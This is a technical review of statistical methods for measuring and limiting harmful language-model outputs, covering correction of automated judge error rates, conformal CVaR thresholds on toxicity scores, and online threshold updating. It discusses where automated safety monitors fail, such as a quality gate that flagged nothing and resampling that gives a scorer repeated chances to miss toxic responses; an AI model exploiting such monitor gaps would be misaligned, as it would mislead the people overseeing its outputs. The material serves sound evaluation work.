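If false alarms are very rare, the flagged rate can serve as a lower bound on the true rate. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) gives its rate of state-aligned responses as "at least 10.91%", because its judges raised no more than three false alarms in 200 checked responses but missed many real cases. The paper adds that comparisons between groups remain approximately right if the judge misses the same share of cases in each, because that share cancels out. But three false alarms in 200 is 1.5%,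 so if a judge with that error rate flagged 1% of a model's outputs, all of the flags could be false.

Sometimes evaluators only need to know whether the true rate of harmful outputs is below an agreed limit. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) converts that limit into a limit on the flagged rate, using the same equation as before. For the example scorer, a limit of 1% becomes 0.02 + 0.88 × 0.01, or 2.88%. This avoids dividing by J, but the new limit is only as accurate as the estimate of specificity.

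Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, use bounds on the judge's two error rates to get a more precise single estimate of the harm rate. They estimate all three rates together, keeping the error rates within ranges calculated from the human labels. This adds a little bias but reduces random error. When they estimated how often the model Alpaca-7B gave unsafe responses, the mean squared error was about 9% lower than with the best existing methods. It was about 30% lower when they also grouped the responses by the judge's confidence and had few human labels. A 30% reduction is roughly what 40% more labels would achieve.

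### A quality gate that flagged nothing

No correction based on error rates can work if the scorer never flags anything. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes food and drink orders for a Singapore coffee brand. Its defects are transaction errors, such as adding unordered items to the cart, not toxic outputs. In a batch of 100 simulated conversations, the agent's automated quality gate flagged none, while human review confirmed 23 distinct defects. In another batch, the gate caught two of nine recurring problems. The paper's title reflects a pooled catch rate estimated at about 18%.

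When the flagged rate is zero, the Rogan-Gladen numerator is specificity minus 1, so the corrected rate is zero or negative however many outputs are harmful. PPI still gives the human raters' rate, because the flagged rate is zero in both samples and so there is no adjustment.

When a scorer flags no outputs, the result can still put an upper limit on the true rate of harmful outputs if the scorer's sensitivity is known. Zero flags in 1,000 outputs limits the true rate to about 0.3% if sensitivity is 0.9, and to about 1.5% if it is 0.2. If sensitivity could be zero, the result puts no limit on the true rate.

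The ordering agent's gate had little chance of catching these defects because it failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a hard-coded rule. It did not use the scores from the language model that judged quality. That judge noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, but none of the notes made the gate fail a conversation. The judge could score only intent, brand voice and personalisation, so it put 113 of its 114 notes about confirmations and carts under brand voice. The study is therefore weak evidence about what model judges can detect, but better evidence that developers need to measure the sensitivity of the whole system that produces a published rate, including the step that turns the judge's output into a flag.

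Zhang and colleagues calculate that if a gate flags 10% of conversations, the true rate could be 29% to 56%. They present this only as an illustration. The sensitivity they used, about 20%, is the share of recurring problems the gate caught, not the share of faulty conversations it caught. They assumed the specificity instead of measuring it.

### How much harm, but not which outputs

A corrected rate doesn't change the verdict on any output. In the running example, the developer learns that about 1,000 of 100,000 outputs are harmful, but not which of the 2,880 flags are false alarms or which harmful outputs the scorer passed.

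The corrected rate, like any prevalence figure, also doesn't measure severity. PPI can estimate the average severity rating instead of the rate of harmful outputs, and Chen, Lu and colleagues test it on continuous outcomes. But when 99% of outputs are harmless, the worst ones barely change the average.

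## Conformal tail risk control: a threshold that caps the worst human ratings

A developer can use a threshold on an automated scorer to decide which of a model's outputs to release, but the right threshold depends on how people would rate the outputs that get through. In *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, Chen and colleagues use human ratings to choose a threshold that keeps the average rating of the worst outputs (CVaR) below a target, with a chosen confidence such as 95%. Their method doesn't retrain the language model or the scorer. The guarantee holds even if the scorer agrees poorly with people, but the threshold then has to reject many harmless outputs as well.

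### From candidate responses to one rating per prompt

The operator starts with a sample of prompts like those users will send. The language model writes several candidate responses to each prompt, people rate each candidate for harm, and the scorer scores it. For any threshold, the operator keeps the candidates that score below it and records the worst human rating among them for each prompt. If no candidate scores below the threshold, the model declines to answer, which counts as a rating of zero.

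Suppose a prompt has four candidates with machine scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7, and people rate them 0, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6.

| Threshold | Candidates kept | Worst human rating | Average human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | None | 0 | None |
| 0.15 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.13 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 0.6 | 0.25 |

Raising the threshold only adds candidates, so the worst rating never falls, even though the scorer has the second and third candidates in the wrong order. The average rating can fall, as it does when the third candidate is added.

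Using the worst rating also makes the limit apply to whichever kept candidate the operator sends, so the operator can pick the most informative one. But it makes the method somewhat overcautious. If one of ten kept candidates is rated 0.5 and the others are rated 0, the prompt counts as 0.5, although a random pick would show the user that response only one time in ten.

Rating all 32 candidates for each of a hundred prompts takes 3,200 human ratings, which cost about $670 at 21 cents per rating with one rater per response. The operator can avoid some of these ratings by having people rate the lowest-scoring candidates first. The method works upwards from the lowest threshold and stops at the first one that fails, so it never uses the ratings of candidates that score above that threshold.

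### The estimate and its margin of error

At each threshold, the operator now has one worst rating per prompt and calculates the CVaR of these ratings. Suppose the aim is to keep the CVaR of the worst 20% at or below 0.3 with 95% confidence, and that ten prompts have these worst ratings at some threshold:

0, 0, 0, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.1, 0.1, 0.15, 0.25

The worst 20% are 0.15 and 0.25, so the estimate is 0.20. That is below the target, but it relies on two prompts, so the operator needs an upper confidence bound, a figure that the true CVaR should exceed only 5% of the time. Chen and colleagues' formula for CVaR gives

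upper bound = estimate + 1.645 × s / ((1 − β) × √n)

The number of prompts is n, and β is 0.8, the level above which the tail begins. The number 1.645 is the normal distribution's value for one-sided 95% confidence. To get s, the operator raises every rating below the 80% quantile to that quantile and takes the standard deviation of the result. The quantile is 0.1, so the list becomes eight ratings of 0.1, one of 0.15 and one of 0.25. Its standard deviation, s, is 0.048.

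The reason for raising the low ratings is that CVaR can be calculated from the average of the raised list, which is 0.12:

CVaR = 0.1 + (0.12 − 0.1) / 0.2 = 0.20

CVaR is therefore calculated from an ordinary average, but dividing by 0.2 makes any error in that average five times as large. The margin of error is 1.645 × 0.048 / (0.2 × √10), or 0.13, so the upper bound is 0.33 and the threshold fails. With a hundred prompts in the same proportions, the estimate is still 0.20 but the margin shrinks to 0.04, so the upper bound is 0.24 and the threshold passes.

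The paper's printed formulas have two omissions that matter for implementation. The general variance formula leaves out the ratings, so it would give any set of ten prompts the same margin, and one line of the text omits the division by √n. This section uses the paper's separate formula for CVaR and divides by √n, as the paper's algorithm does.

The operator repeats the calculation over a grid of thresholds and chooses the largest one that passes along with every lower threshold. If the hundred-prompt example above used a threshold of 0.4, and the next threshold, 0.5, has an upper bound of 0.32, which is too high, the operator uses 0.4.

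Chen and colleagues also suggest using the procedure in reverse to give machine scores a meaning. Each response's new score would be the lowest CVaR target at which the system would accept it. If targets of 0.25, 0.30 and 0.35 led to thresholds of 0.38, 0.43 and 0.50, a response with a machine score of 0.45 would get a new score of 0.35. This would recalibrate machine scores using the tail of the human ratings instead of the frequency of harm, but they leave the theory for later work.

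### Why checking many thresholds is safe

The operator can test a hundred thresholds and still have at most a 5% chance of choosing one that is too high, even though a hundred tests with a 5% chance of error each would normally make at least one error likely. This works because the true CVaR, like the worst rating for each prompt, never falls as the threshold rises. Suppose the true CVaR reaches the target of 0.3 at a threshold of 0.45. The operator can choose a threshold that is too high only if 0.45 also passes, which requires the upper bound at 0.45 to be too low. That happens at most 5% of the time.

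This argument comes from *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021), which applied it to models that return a set of answers, such as the possible diagnoses for a brain scan. Missing a stroke might count as a loss of 100 and missing a normal result as 0.1, and the method makes the sets large enough to keep the average loss below a limit. It is one of the conformal methods, which use a held-out labelled sample to give guarantees about a model without assuming anything about how the model works.

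*Conformal Risk Control* (2022) introduced a simpler rule for average loss. Overman and Bayati (2025), in *Conformal Arbitrage*, write it as

n/(n + 1) × average loss in the sample + B/(n + 1) ≤ α

where B is the largest possible loss and α is the target. The second term acts as if one extra case had the worst possible outcome. The guarantee is different from Bates and colleagues'. As *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains, it averages over the calibration data as well as the new case, so an unlucky sample can produce a threshold that is too loose as long as other samples make up for it. Bates and colleagues instead limit how often that happens, and so do Chen and colleagues. For an operator who will label one sample and use one threshold for months, their kind of guarantee seems more useful.

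*Conformal Risk Control* also proves that without monotonicity, when the loss can fall as the threshold changes in the riskier direction, the rule can let the expected loss get arbitrarily close to its maximum. An operator who replaced the worst rating with the average rating would lose the guarantee, because the average can fall as the threshold becomes riskier.

Both methods limit only the average loss. *Quantile Risk Control* (Snell, Zollo and colleagues, 2022) extended the approach to the tail. It put a confidence bound on the whole distribution of losses, which gives bounds on VaR, CVaR and similar measures. *Prompt Risk Control* (2023) used such bounds to choose among candidate prompts for a language model, keeping only those whose measured risk, such as toxicity, stays below a limit with a set confidence. Chen and colleagues apply the idea to a threshold on responses and replace the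 bound with a tighter one.

### Three bounds on the same ratings

Chen and colleagues' bound comes from the theory of **L-statistics**, which are weighted sums of sorted values. CVaR is an L-statistic because it gives equal weight to the ratings in the tail and no weight to the rest. In large samples, such sums approximately follow a normal distribution, which is where the 1.645 comes from.

They compare it with two bounds that cover the whole distribution. The first uses the **Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality**, which limits how far the share of sampled ratings below any value can be from the true share. At 95% confidence, the limit is

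ε = √(ln(2/0.05) / (2n))

or 13.6 percentage points for a hundred prompts. The true 80% quantile could therefore be as high as the sample's 93.6% quantile. For the top 13.6% of prompts, the sample gives no upper limit at all, so the method assumes the maximum rating of 1.0.

| Bound on CVaR | 10 prompts | 100 prompts | Prompts needed to get below 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-statistic | 0.33 | 0.24 | 20 |
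| DKW | 1.00 | 0.76 | About 3,300 |

The DKW limit is far too wide near the top because its width is the same everywhere. If 3% of prompts led to ratings worse than some level, a random sample of 100 prompts would include none of them about 5% of the time. A cautious operator should therefore allow for about 3% of prompts leading to ratings worse than any in the sample, but the DKW limit allows for nearly 14%.

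The **Berk-Jones bound** corrects this by using a different margin at each rank. With a hundred prompts, the share of all prompts that fall below the 50th sampled rating has a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points, while the standard deviation for the 99th is only 1.4 points. The bound can therefore be much tighter at the top ranks, which determine CVaR. On an object-recognition task, Snell and colleagues could guarantee only that CVaR was at most 0.971 with a bound closely related to DKW, but Berk-Jones lowered that limit to 0.453. The actual CVaR was a little over 0.2 in both cases.

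Chen and colleagues correctly argue that DKW and Berk-Jones are conservative because they cover every possible weighting of the ratings at once, while an operator needs only one. Snell and colleagues had already addressed part of this problem with a truncated version of Berk-Jones that ignores the low ratings, which reduced the guarantee on the same task from 0.453 to 0.419. Chen and colleagues compare their bound with the ordinary version, so their advantage over the best earlier bound is probably a little smaller than their results suggest.

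DKW and Berk-Jones do have the important advantage of being valid for samples of any size, whereas the L-statistic bound is an approximation that becomes accurate as the sample grows.

### An experiment without human raters

To test the method, Chen and colleagues took 10,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and had Meta's open model Llama 2 7B write 40 responses to each. They filtered the responses for quality and variety and kept at most 32 per prompt. The quality filter alone removed about half of the responses, because its cut-off was the median perplexity.

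The "human" ratings of these responses came from the original Detoxify classifier, not from people. The "machine" scores came from three copies of Detoxify that the researchers had retrained on only the most and least toxic comments in Jigsaw's collection. The copies were trained on the most extreme 15%, 30% and 70% of comments, and their Spearman correlations with the original were 0.57, 0.68 and 0.78. Chen and colleagues call the benchmark semi-synthetic and chose it because human ratings are expensive. At 21 cents per response, rating up to 32 responses to each of the 6,000 calibration prompts could have cost $40,000.

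They used 60% of the prompts to choose a threshold and the other 40% to test it. The tails were the worst 50%, 25% and 10%, and the CVaR targets ran from 0.15 to 0.35. For comparison, leaving out the worst 10% of the "human" scores lowered CVaR to about 0.36, and leaving out the worst 20% lowered it to about 0.14.

All three bounds kept the CVaR of the test prompts at or below the target, for all three scorers. The L-statistic bound came closest to the target, followed by Berk-Jones and then DKW. The L-statistic bound's advantage grew as the tail became narrower. This fits the example above, because the cruder bounds are based on the worst case for the very top of the distribution.

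This is good evidence that the mathematics works with thousands of prompts, but weaker evidence for the 95% confidence level. The results are averages over 15 random splits of the data (three for Berk-Jones, which takes much longer to compute), so they don't show how often a single threshold exceeded its target. Even if none of the 15 did, the true failure rate could be as high as 18%.

The experiment provides little evidence of how the method would perform with human raters. Each "machine" started as a copy of the "human", so the two probably share many errors. If both give a low score to a hateful statement that contains no slurs, it counts as harmless in the experiment. With real ratings, the guarantee would still apply, because it holds however much the scorer and raters disagree. But the threshold might have to be much lower, and the experiment can't be used to estimate by how much.

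### The cost of a scorer that disagrees with people

For each threshold, Chen and colleagues measure how many responses the language model has to write to get one that passes. If a share p of the responses to a prompt score below the threshold, the model needs 1/p attempts on average. They then average 1/p over all prompts.

The model needed fewer attempts to produce a response that the threshold accepted as the scorer's correlation with the "human" ratings rose from 0.57 to 0.78. Suppose a prompt has ten equally likely responses, and people would object to one of them. If the scorer gives that response the highest score, a threshold just below it accepts the other nine, and the model needs 1.1 attempts on average. If the scorer ranks it sixth from the bottom, the threshold must also exclude four harmless responses, and the average rises to two attempts. If the scorer gives it the lowest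 score, no threshold can exclude it without excluding every response.

This cost depends on where the scorer ranks the responses that people rate worst. Spearman correlation is an unreliable guide to it, because even a scorer with a correlation of 0.94 can give those responses its lowest scores, as in the earlier example. The trend in the experiment is probably so neat because the researchers made all three scorers in the same way.

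The average number of attempts per prompt can also hide a few very difficult prompts. If every response passes for 99 prompts but only one in a thousand passes for the hundredth, the average is about 11 attempts, even though 99 prompts need only one attempt and the other needs about a thousand.

A threshold that is too cautious has the same drawback as a poor scorer. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) used their 2025 method as a baseline in *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference*, testing it on responses from Llama 3.2-3B, again with Detoxify scores in place of human ratings. With 1,000 calibration samples and a CVaR target of 0.1, the method set the threshold so low that they describe the result as severely over-conservative. So although the L-statistic bound is tighter than the alternatives, it doesn't always bring CVaR close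 to the target.

### Small samples that miss the tail

The theorem for the L-statistic version is asymptotic, so the 95% confidence holds only in the limit of infinitely many prompts, although the introduction to the 2025 paper states that the guarantees are finite-sample. The approximation should be good in the experiment, which used 6,000 calibration prompts, because even the worst 10% contains 600 ratings. It can fail badly with the small sets of labels that most operators can afford.

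Suppose at some threshold, 2.5% of prompts have a worst rating of 1.0 and the rest have ratings in the same proportions as in the example. The true CVaR is 0.305, slightly above the target of 0.3. A sample of 50 prompts has a 28% chance of containing no 1.0 ratings. The estimate is then about 0.20 and the upper bound about 0.25, so the threshold passes. The operator believes the chance of error is 5%, but it is at least 28%. With 100 prompts, it is still about 8%.

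The breach can also be larger. If 5% of prompts lead to a rating of 1.0, the true CVaR is 0.41, and a sample of 50 will include none of those prompts about 8% of the time. The operator would get no warning from the formula, because its margin of error is estimated from the same sample that missed the severe ratings. DKW would reject the threshold in all of these cases, because it allows for the possibility that the worst ratings are missing from the sample.

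Yeh, Christianson and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Risk Training*, offer a way to limit CVaR that is valid for any sample size. The operator first chooses a number t without looking at the calibration ratings, then replaces each rating r with

t + max(r − t, 0) / (1 − β)

The average of these values is at least CVaR, so the operator can apply the rule from *Conformal Risk Control* to them. With t = 0.1, the hundred ratings in the example give a value of 0.24, the same as the L-statistic bound, and ten ratings give 0.60. The guarantee holds only on average over calibration samples, although the result appears better for the same labels. With the 50 prompts that happened to miss every severe rating, the rule gives 0.29 and accepts the same bad threshold. The guarantee is only that stricter thresholds from other samples compensate for such mistakes.

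For small samples, the operator has to choose between a bound that may be wrong more often than stated and one that rejects too much. When the harm is serious and there are only a few hundred prompts, Berk-Jones seems the best compromise, preferably in its truncated form.

### What a CVaR limit still allows

Even a valid limit on CVaR permits some very harmful outputs. If 6% of prompts lead to a rating of 1.0 and all others to 0, the CVaR of the worst 20% is 0.06 / 0.2 = 0.3. An operator who wants to prevent harm that occurs once in a thousand prompts has to limit the CVaR of the worst 0.1%. In the experiment's calibration set, that limit would have depended on six prompts.

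The limit also applies to the population of prompts as a whole, not to any particular kind. Suppose nine in ten prompts always lead to a rating of 0, and the tenth, about self-harm, always leads to 0.6. The overall CVaR is again 0.3, but a user who writes only about self-harm gets a response rated 0.6 every time. The operator could calibrate a separate threshold for such prompts, but this requires a separate set of labels. If users begin to send different prompts from those in the calibration sample, the guarantee no longer applies.

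### Refusals that score exactly zero

The theorem behind the L-statistic bound assumes that the worst ratings have a continuous distribution, with no repeated values and no gaps. Refusals violate this assumption because they all count as zero. Human ratings usually violate it too. For example, a panel of five people who answer yes or no can produce only six averages. The experiment used Detoxify, which gives finely graded scores, so it didn't test the method on ratings that take only a few values.

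The violation does not matter if it occurs away from the quantile where the tail begins. *Asymptotics for the expected shortfall* (2016) proves that the estimate of expected shortfall, another name for CVaR, is still approximately normal in large samples if the distribution is continuous and strictly increasing at that quantile. For example, if 30% of prompts end in refusals and the tail begins at the 80th percentile, the zeros are well below that point and do not affect the result.

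If more than 80% of prompts have a rating of zero, the condition fails because the quantile is zero. But CVaR is then the average of all the ratings divided by 0.2, which is approximately normal in large samples even if ratings repeat. The only remaining problem is the narrow case where almost exactly 80% of prompts have ratings at or below some value and there is a gap before the next rating.

In practice, many zeros are a problem because they leave few other ratings. If 990 of 1,000 prompts have a rating of zero, the estimate depends on the other ten, and the normal approximation can be as poor as in the 50-prompt example. Snell and colleagues' bounds avoid the theoretical problem because they are valid for any distribution.

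### Resampling until a response passes

A more serious gap is that calibration and deployment handle a prompt differently when none of its candidates pass the threshold. The calibration procedure gives the prompt a rating of zero, because the model declines to answer. But for deployment, Chen and colleagues recommend generating responses until one passes. The user then gets an answer to a prompt that counted as a refusal during calibration, and nobody has checked how people would rate that answer.

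In the hundred-prompt example, 30 prompts had a worst rating of zero. Suppose that no candidate passed for ten of these. If the model keeps generating candidates, it eventually produces a response to each that scores below the threshold. People may find these responses mild, in which case CVaR does not rise. But if they rate all ten at 0.6, the worst 20 prompts have ten ratings of 0.6 and ten of 0.25, and CVaR is 0.43 instead of 0.20. The deployed system is then well over its target of 0.3, even though the threshold passed calibration with an upper bound of 0.24.

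There is some reason to expect bad ratings here. When nearly every response to a prompt scores as toxic, the rare one that passes may well be toxic too, but mistakenly scored too low. Each new attempt gives the scorer another chance to make this mistake, much as the adversarial methods in the Munich and Mila audit gave their judge thousands of chances to be wrong.

The paper's claim that any choice of response keeps CVaR under control is correct only for responses from the candidate set. The simplest remedy is to stop after the same number of attempts as in calibration and refuse if none passes. The first response that passes is then always one of the candidates, so its rating can't be higher than the worst rating the guarantee covers. The operator must also apply the quality filters used in calibration, which the recommended deployment procedure leaves out. The 2026 paper avoids the problem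 by stating that the model gives no answer when the filter rejects every candidate.

With a limit on attempts, the main drawback is refusals rather than computing time. If 10% of the responses to a prompt score below the threshold, 32 attempts all fail about 3% of the time, and if only 2% do, all 32 fail about half the time. The reported results include the average number of attempts but not how often a system with a limit would refuse, which an operator would need to know.

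At the other extreme, an operator could use a single candidate per prompt. People would then rate one response per prompt instead of 32, and the limit would apply to exactly what users see, without the extra caution of counting the worst of several candidates. But the model would refuse whenever its first response failed. The operator could also replace a refusal with an answer from a more cautious model. Overman and Bayati use a conformal threshold to decide when to pass a question from one model to a safer one or to a human expert, but their guarantee covers the average loss, not the tail.

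## Adjusting the threshold as outputs change

A threshold fitted once is reliable only while new prompts, responses and ratings resemble those in the calibration set. In the earlier example, one prompt in ten was about self-harm and led to a response rated 0.6, which gave a CVaR of 0.3. If the share of self-harm prompts doubles, CVaR doubles to 0.6, even though the operator has not changed the model, the scorer or the threshold.

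The same can happen when a developer updates the language model, when a company retrains the scorer without notice, as Jigsaw did with Perspective API, or when new raters apply a stricter standard. In 2026, Chen and colleagues published an online method that adjusts the threshold after every round of human ratings instead of fitting it once.

### CVaR as a minimum over a cut-off

The online method relies on a formula that Rockafellar and Uryasev published in 2000:

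CVaR = minimum over c of [c + average of max(rating − c, 0) / (1 − β)]

Here β is the level at which the tail begins, and c is an auxiliary cut-off on the scale of human ratings, separate from the threshold, which applies to machine scores. For the ten ratings used earlier to introduce CVaR (0, 0, 0, 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9) and the worst 20%, the formula gives:

| Cut-off c | Average excess over c | Excess divided by 0.2 | Total |
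|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.22 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| 0.6 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |

The minimum is 0.75, the average of 0.6 and 0.9, and every cut-off from 0.3 to 0.6 gives it. Any other fixed cut-off gives a higher total, so a poor choice can only overstate the tail risk. Yeh and colleagues used the same expression with a cut-off chosen in advance, whereas the online method learns the cut-off as ratings come in.

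### Why a rule for average harm is not enough

Controlling the average rating online is fairly easy. The approach in *Conformal Decision Theory* (2023) leads to a simple update:

new threshold = old threshold + step size × (target − rating)

Adding up the updates over T rounds gives

average rating − target = (first threshold − last threshold) / (step size × T)

The threshold can't fall far, because once it is low enough to reject every output, the ratings are zero and the threshold rises again. The average rating can therefore exceed the target by at most an amount proportional to 1/T, whatever the data.

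This argument doesn't work for CVaR, because CVaR is not an average over rounds. Ten ratings of 0.2 have the same average as eight ratings of 0 and two of 1.0, but the CVaR of the worst 20% is 0.2 for the first list and 1.0 for the second. Whether a rating belongs to the tail depends on the other ratings.

An operator could avoid this problem by fixing the cut-off at 0 and keeping the average rating at or below 0.06, which guarantees a CVaR of at most 0.06 / 0.2 = 0.3. But this rule would reject the first list, which has an average of 0.2, even though its CVaR is acceptable. A less strict rule needs a cut-off close to the best one, which changes with the data.

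A moving cut-off creates a different problem because it can lower the average. If it equalled the rating in every round, the expression in the formula would also equal the rating, and would average 0.2 over the second list instead of 1.0. Chen and colleagues therefore had to prove that their moving cut-off can't make the average much lower than the best fixed cut-off would.

### Two rounds of the online method

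In each round, people rate the candidate responses that pass the current threshold. As in the fixed-threshold method, the worst rating counts, and a refusal counts as zero. The online method then makes three calculations:

1. The surrogate, which is the round's contribution to the formula: c + max(rating − c, 0) / (1 − β).
2. The new threshold: old threshold − step size × (surrogate − target).
3. The new cut-off: the c between 0 and 1 that minimises the sum of the surrogates for all ratings so far, plus a penalty of √q × (c − 0.5)².

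The penalty keeps the cut-off from changing sharply while there are few ratings. For the worst 20%, q starts at 16. It grows by 1 after a rating at or below the cut-off and by 16 after a rating above it.

Suppose the CVaR target is 0.3, the step size is 0.05, and the threshold and cut-off both start at 0.5.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Cut-off | 0.50 | 0.38 |
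| Human rating | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Surrogate | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| New threshold | 0.49 | 0.43 |
| New cut-off | 0.38 | 0.60 |

In round 1, the rating is below the cut-off, so the surrogate equals the cut-off, 0.5. This is above the target, so the threshold falls by 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01 even though the response was mild. The new cut-off is 0.38, the value of c that minimises c + √17 × (c − 0.5)².

In round 2, the rating exceeds the cut-off by 0.22. The surrogate is therefore 0.38 + 0.22 / 0.2, or about 1.5, and the threshold falls by 0.06. The sum that determines the next cut-off is now lowest at 0.6, the rating people just gave.

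The threshold rises only when the surrogate is below the target, which also requires a cut-off below the target. If the second rating had also been 0.1, the cut-off would have dropped to 0.26, and a third mild rating would have raised the threshold by 0.002. A third rating of 1.0 would instead have lowered it by 0.18, so the method tightens much faster than it loosens.

### A guarantee for any sequence of ratings

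After T rounds, the CVaR of all the ratings so far is at most

target + C / √T

where C is a constant that depends on the settings but not on the data. The bound holds for every possible sequence of ratings, even if an adversary who knows the current threshold chooses what comes next. It has no 5% chance of failure and doesn't depend on how well the scorer agrees with people. The ratings only have to stay within a fixed range, and rejecting everything has to count as zero harm.

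However, the constant is large and grows quickly as the tail narrows. The next table uses the tightest bound in the paper's proof, with a target of 0.1, a step size of 0.05 and a starting threshold of 0.5. "None" means the bound is above 1.0, the maximum rating.

| Tail | Limit on CVaR after 1,000 rounds | After 10,000 | After 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst 25% | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Worst 15% | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
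| Worst 10% | None | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| Worst 1% | None | None | None |

These limits are for the worst possible data, and real results should be much closer to the target. But the guarantee is of little use to an operator in the first few thousand rounds, or to one concerned with the worst 1% of responses. The excess shrinks with 1/√T, compared with 1/T for average loss. Chen and colleagues attribute the slower rate to the difficulty of learning about a tail from rare events.

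The guarantee also covers the whole history, not any particular week. The worst 15% of 10,000 ratings is 1,500. If 100 of those are 1.0 and the rest are 0, CVaR is only 0.07, so the system could give 100 of the worst possible responses in a row without exceeding a target of 0.1. In practice, the updates would lower the threshold long before that. With the cut-off near zero, each rating of 1.0 lowers the threshold by 0.33, so two or three would make the system reject everything. The threshold can fall this quickly only if ratings arrive promptly.

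### The toxicity experiment

Chen and colleagues tested the method on responses from Llama 3.2-3B, again using prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. As in the 2025 experiment, the "human" ratings came from Detoxify and the machine scores came from a retrained copy of it.

The researchers created shifts by ranking each prompt's candidate responses by machine score and changing which part of the ranking they drew from:

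- **Uniform.** Every rank was equally likely throughout.
- **Adversarial.** The draws moved gradually towards the most toxic responses.
- **Adversarial with jumps.** The draws followed a similar trend with sudden spikes and dips. At the extremes, the average draw was one-third or five-sixths of the way up the ranking.

The target CVaR was 0.1, and the tails ranged from the worst 10% to the worst 25%. CVaR settled near the target in all three regimes, but it fluctuated more and took longer to settle when the responses were changing. The threshold stayed fairly stable in the uniform regime and fell substantially in the other two. The researchers left out the first 100 rounds, when the guarantee is weakest.

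The experiment compared the online method with the overcautious fixed threshold mentioned earlier, which kept CVaR well below the target in every regime, including the two where the responses got worse. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the online method can avoid needless rejections, but it includes no case where a fixed threshold let too much harm through.

The type of shift may be part of the reason, because the researchers made responses worse according to the machine score, and a threshold on that score rejects exactly those responses. A harder test would add harmful responses with low machine scores, which the online method could exclude only by rejecting nearly everything.

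A second experiment, on investment, shows the risk of a fixed setting more clearly. The method chose how to split money between American stocks and government bonds from 1991 to 2025. With a fixed split, tail losses rose sharply in the 2008 financial crisis and after the COVID-19 pandemic began, while the online method kept them near the target with moderate fluctuations. However, an operator has to pay people to rate responses, while an investor learns each day's loss for free.

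### Late, sparse and missing ratings

At 21 cents per rating and one rating per round, 10,000 rounds cost $2,100. A service that answers a million prompts a day would have to spend $210,000 a day to rate them all, and more if several candidates pass the threshold for each prompt.

Ratings also arrive late. Wang and Simeone (2026), in *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control*, study this problem for average loss. If the operator applies each update when the rating arrives, the bound on the gap between average loss and its target includes the term

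(longest delay + 1) / T

with the delay measured in rounds. A delay of 1,000 rounds adds about 0.1 to the bound after 10,000 rounds. A busy service can reach that delay within minutes, even if its raters are quick.

Late ratings can also make the CVaR method lower the threshold too far. Suppose ten ratings of 1.0 arrive together when the threshold is 0.5, the cut-off is near zero, and the other settings are as in the toxicity experiment with the worst 15%. The ratings would lower the threshold by 3.3, to −2.8. It could then rise by at most 0.005 per round, so the system would refuse every prompt for more than 500 rounds. If the ratings had arrived immediately, the threshold would have stopped falling after two of them, once it was below zero.

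If the operator can afford to rate only some responses, the usual remedy is to choose them at random and enlarge each update to make up for the missing ratings. *Online Conformal Probabilistic Numerics via Adaptive Edge-Cloud Offloading* (2025) divides each update by the probability of getting a label, so if people rate 1% of responses, each update is 100 times as large. A rating of 1.0 would then lower the threshold by 33 instead of 0.33, so the operator would need a step size about 100 times smaller. With that step size, the threshold would move as far per rating as before but take about 100 times as many responses to react to a shift.

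Wang and Simeone also consider a limit on how many responses can await a rating at once. Their method picks responses at random, follows them for a limited time and enlarges the updates. For 10,000 rounds and delays of up to 100 rounds, reviewing about five responses at a time is enough for the error to shrink at the same rate as with unlimited capacity, although the error may be several times larger.

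Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*, go further and assume that nobody ever checks a released output. In each round, the system either acts on its own or asks for the correct label. Their example is a safety monitor that passes some inputs to a person or a stronger model. Their method controls how often a set of predicted labels contains the right one, and the shortfall shrinks with the cube root of the number of rounds. Over a million rounds, it asks for about 10,000 labels, or 1%. Unlike the guarantee for CVaR, theirs requires inputs that don't change in response to the system's decisions, which rules out a user who probes the system for weaknesses.

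None of these results covers CVaR, for which sparse ratings are a bigger problem. An operator who rates a random 1% of 10,000 responses will see only about 15 of the 1,500 in the worst 15%.

Treating unrated responses as harmless would be worse than ignoring them. With a target of 0.1 and a cut-off near zero, each response recorded as zero raises the threshold by 0.005. If the raters were away for 100 rounds and the software recorded zeros, the threshold could climb from 0.3 to 0.8 even though no one had read a response. Leaving the threshold unchanged until ratings resume avoids this, but a fixed threshold has no guarantee against new kinds of prompts.

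The method also adjusts the threshold when the raters' standards change. If a new team is more lenient than the last, the threshold rises even though the outputs are the same. An operator can detect this by having each new team rate some of the same old responses.

### Reweighting old ratings for a known shift

If only the mix of prompts has changed, the operator may be able to reuse old ratings. Each calibration prompt gets a weight:

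weight = how common such prompts are now / how common they were in the calibration set

In the opening example, the share of self-harm prompts rises from 10% to 20%, so each of these prompts gets a weight of 2 and every other prompt gets 0.8 / 0.9, or about 0.89. The weighted CVaR is 0.6, which correctly shows that the old threshold is now too high.

*Prompt Risk Control* describes a version for operators who have new prompts but no ratings for them. A classifier learns to tell old prompts from new ones, and its predictions give an estimated weight for each old prompt, with a margin of error. The method then keeps each rated example with a probability proportional to its weight, calculates a bound from the kept examples, and loosens the bound to allow for errors in the weights.

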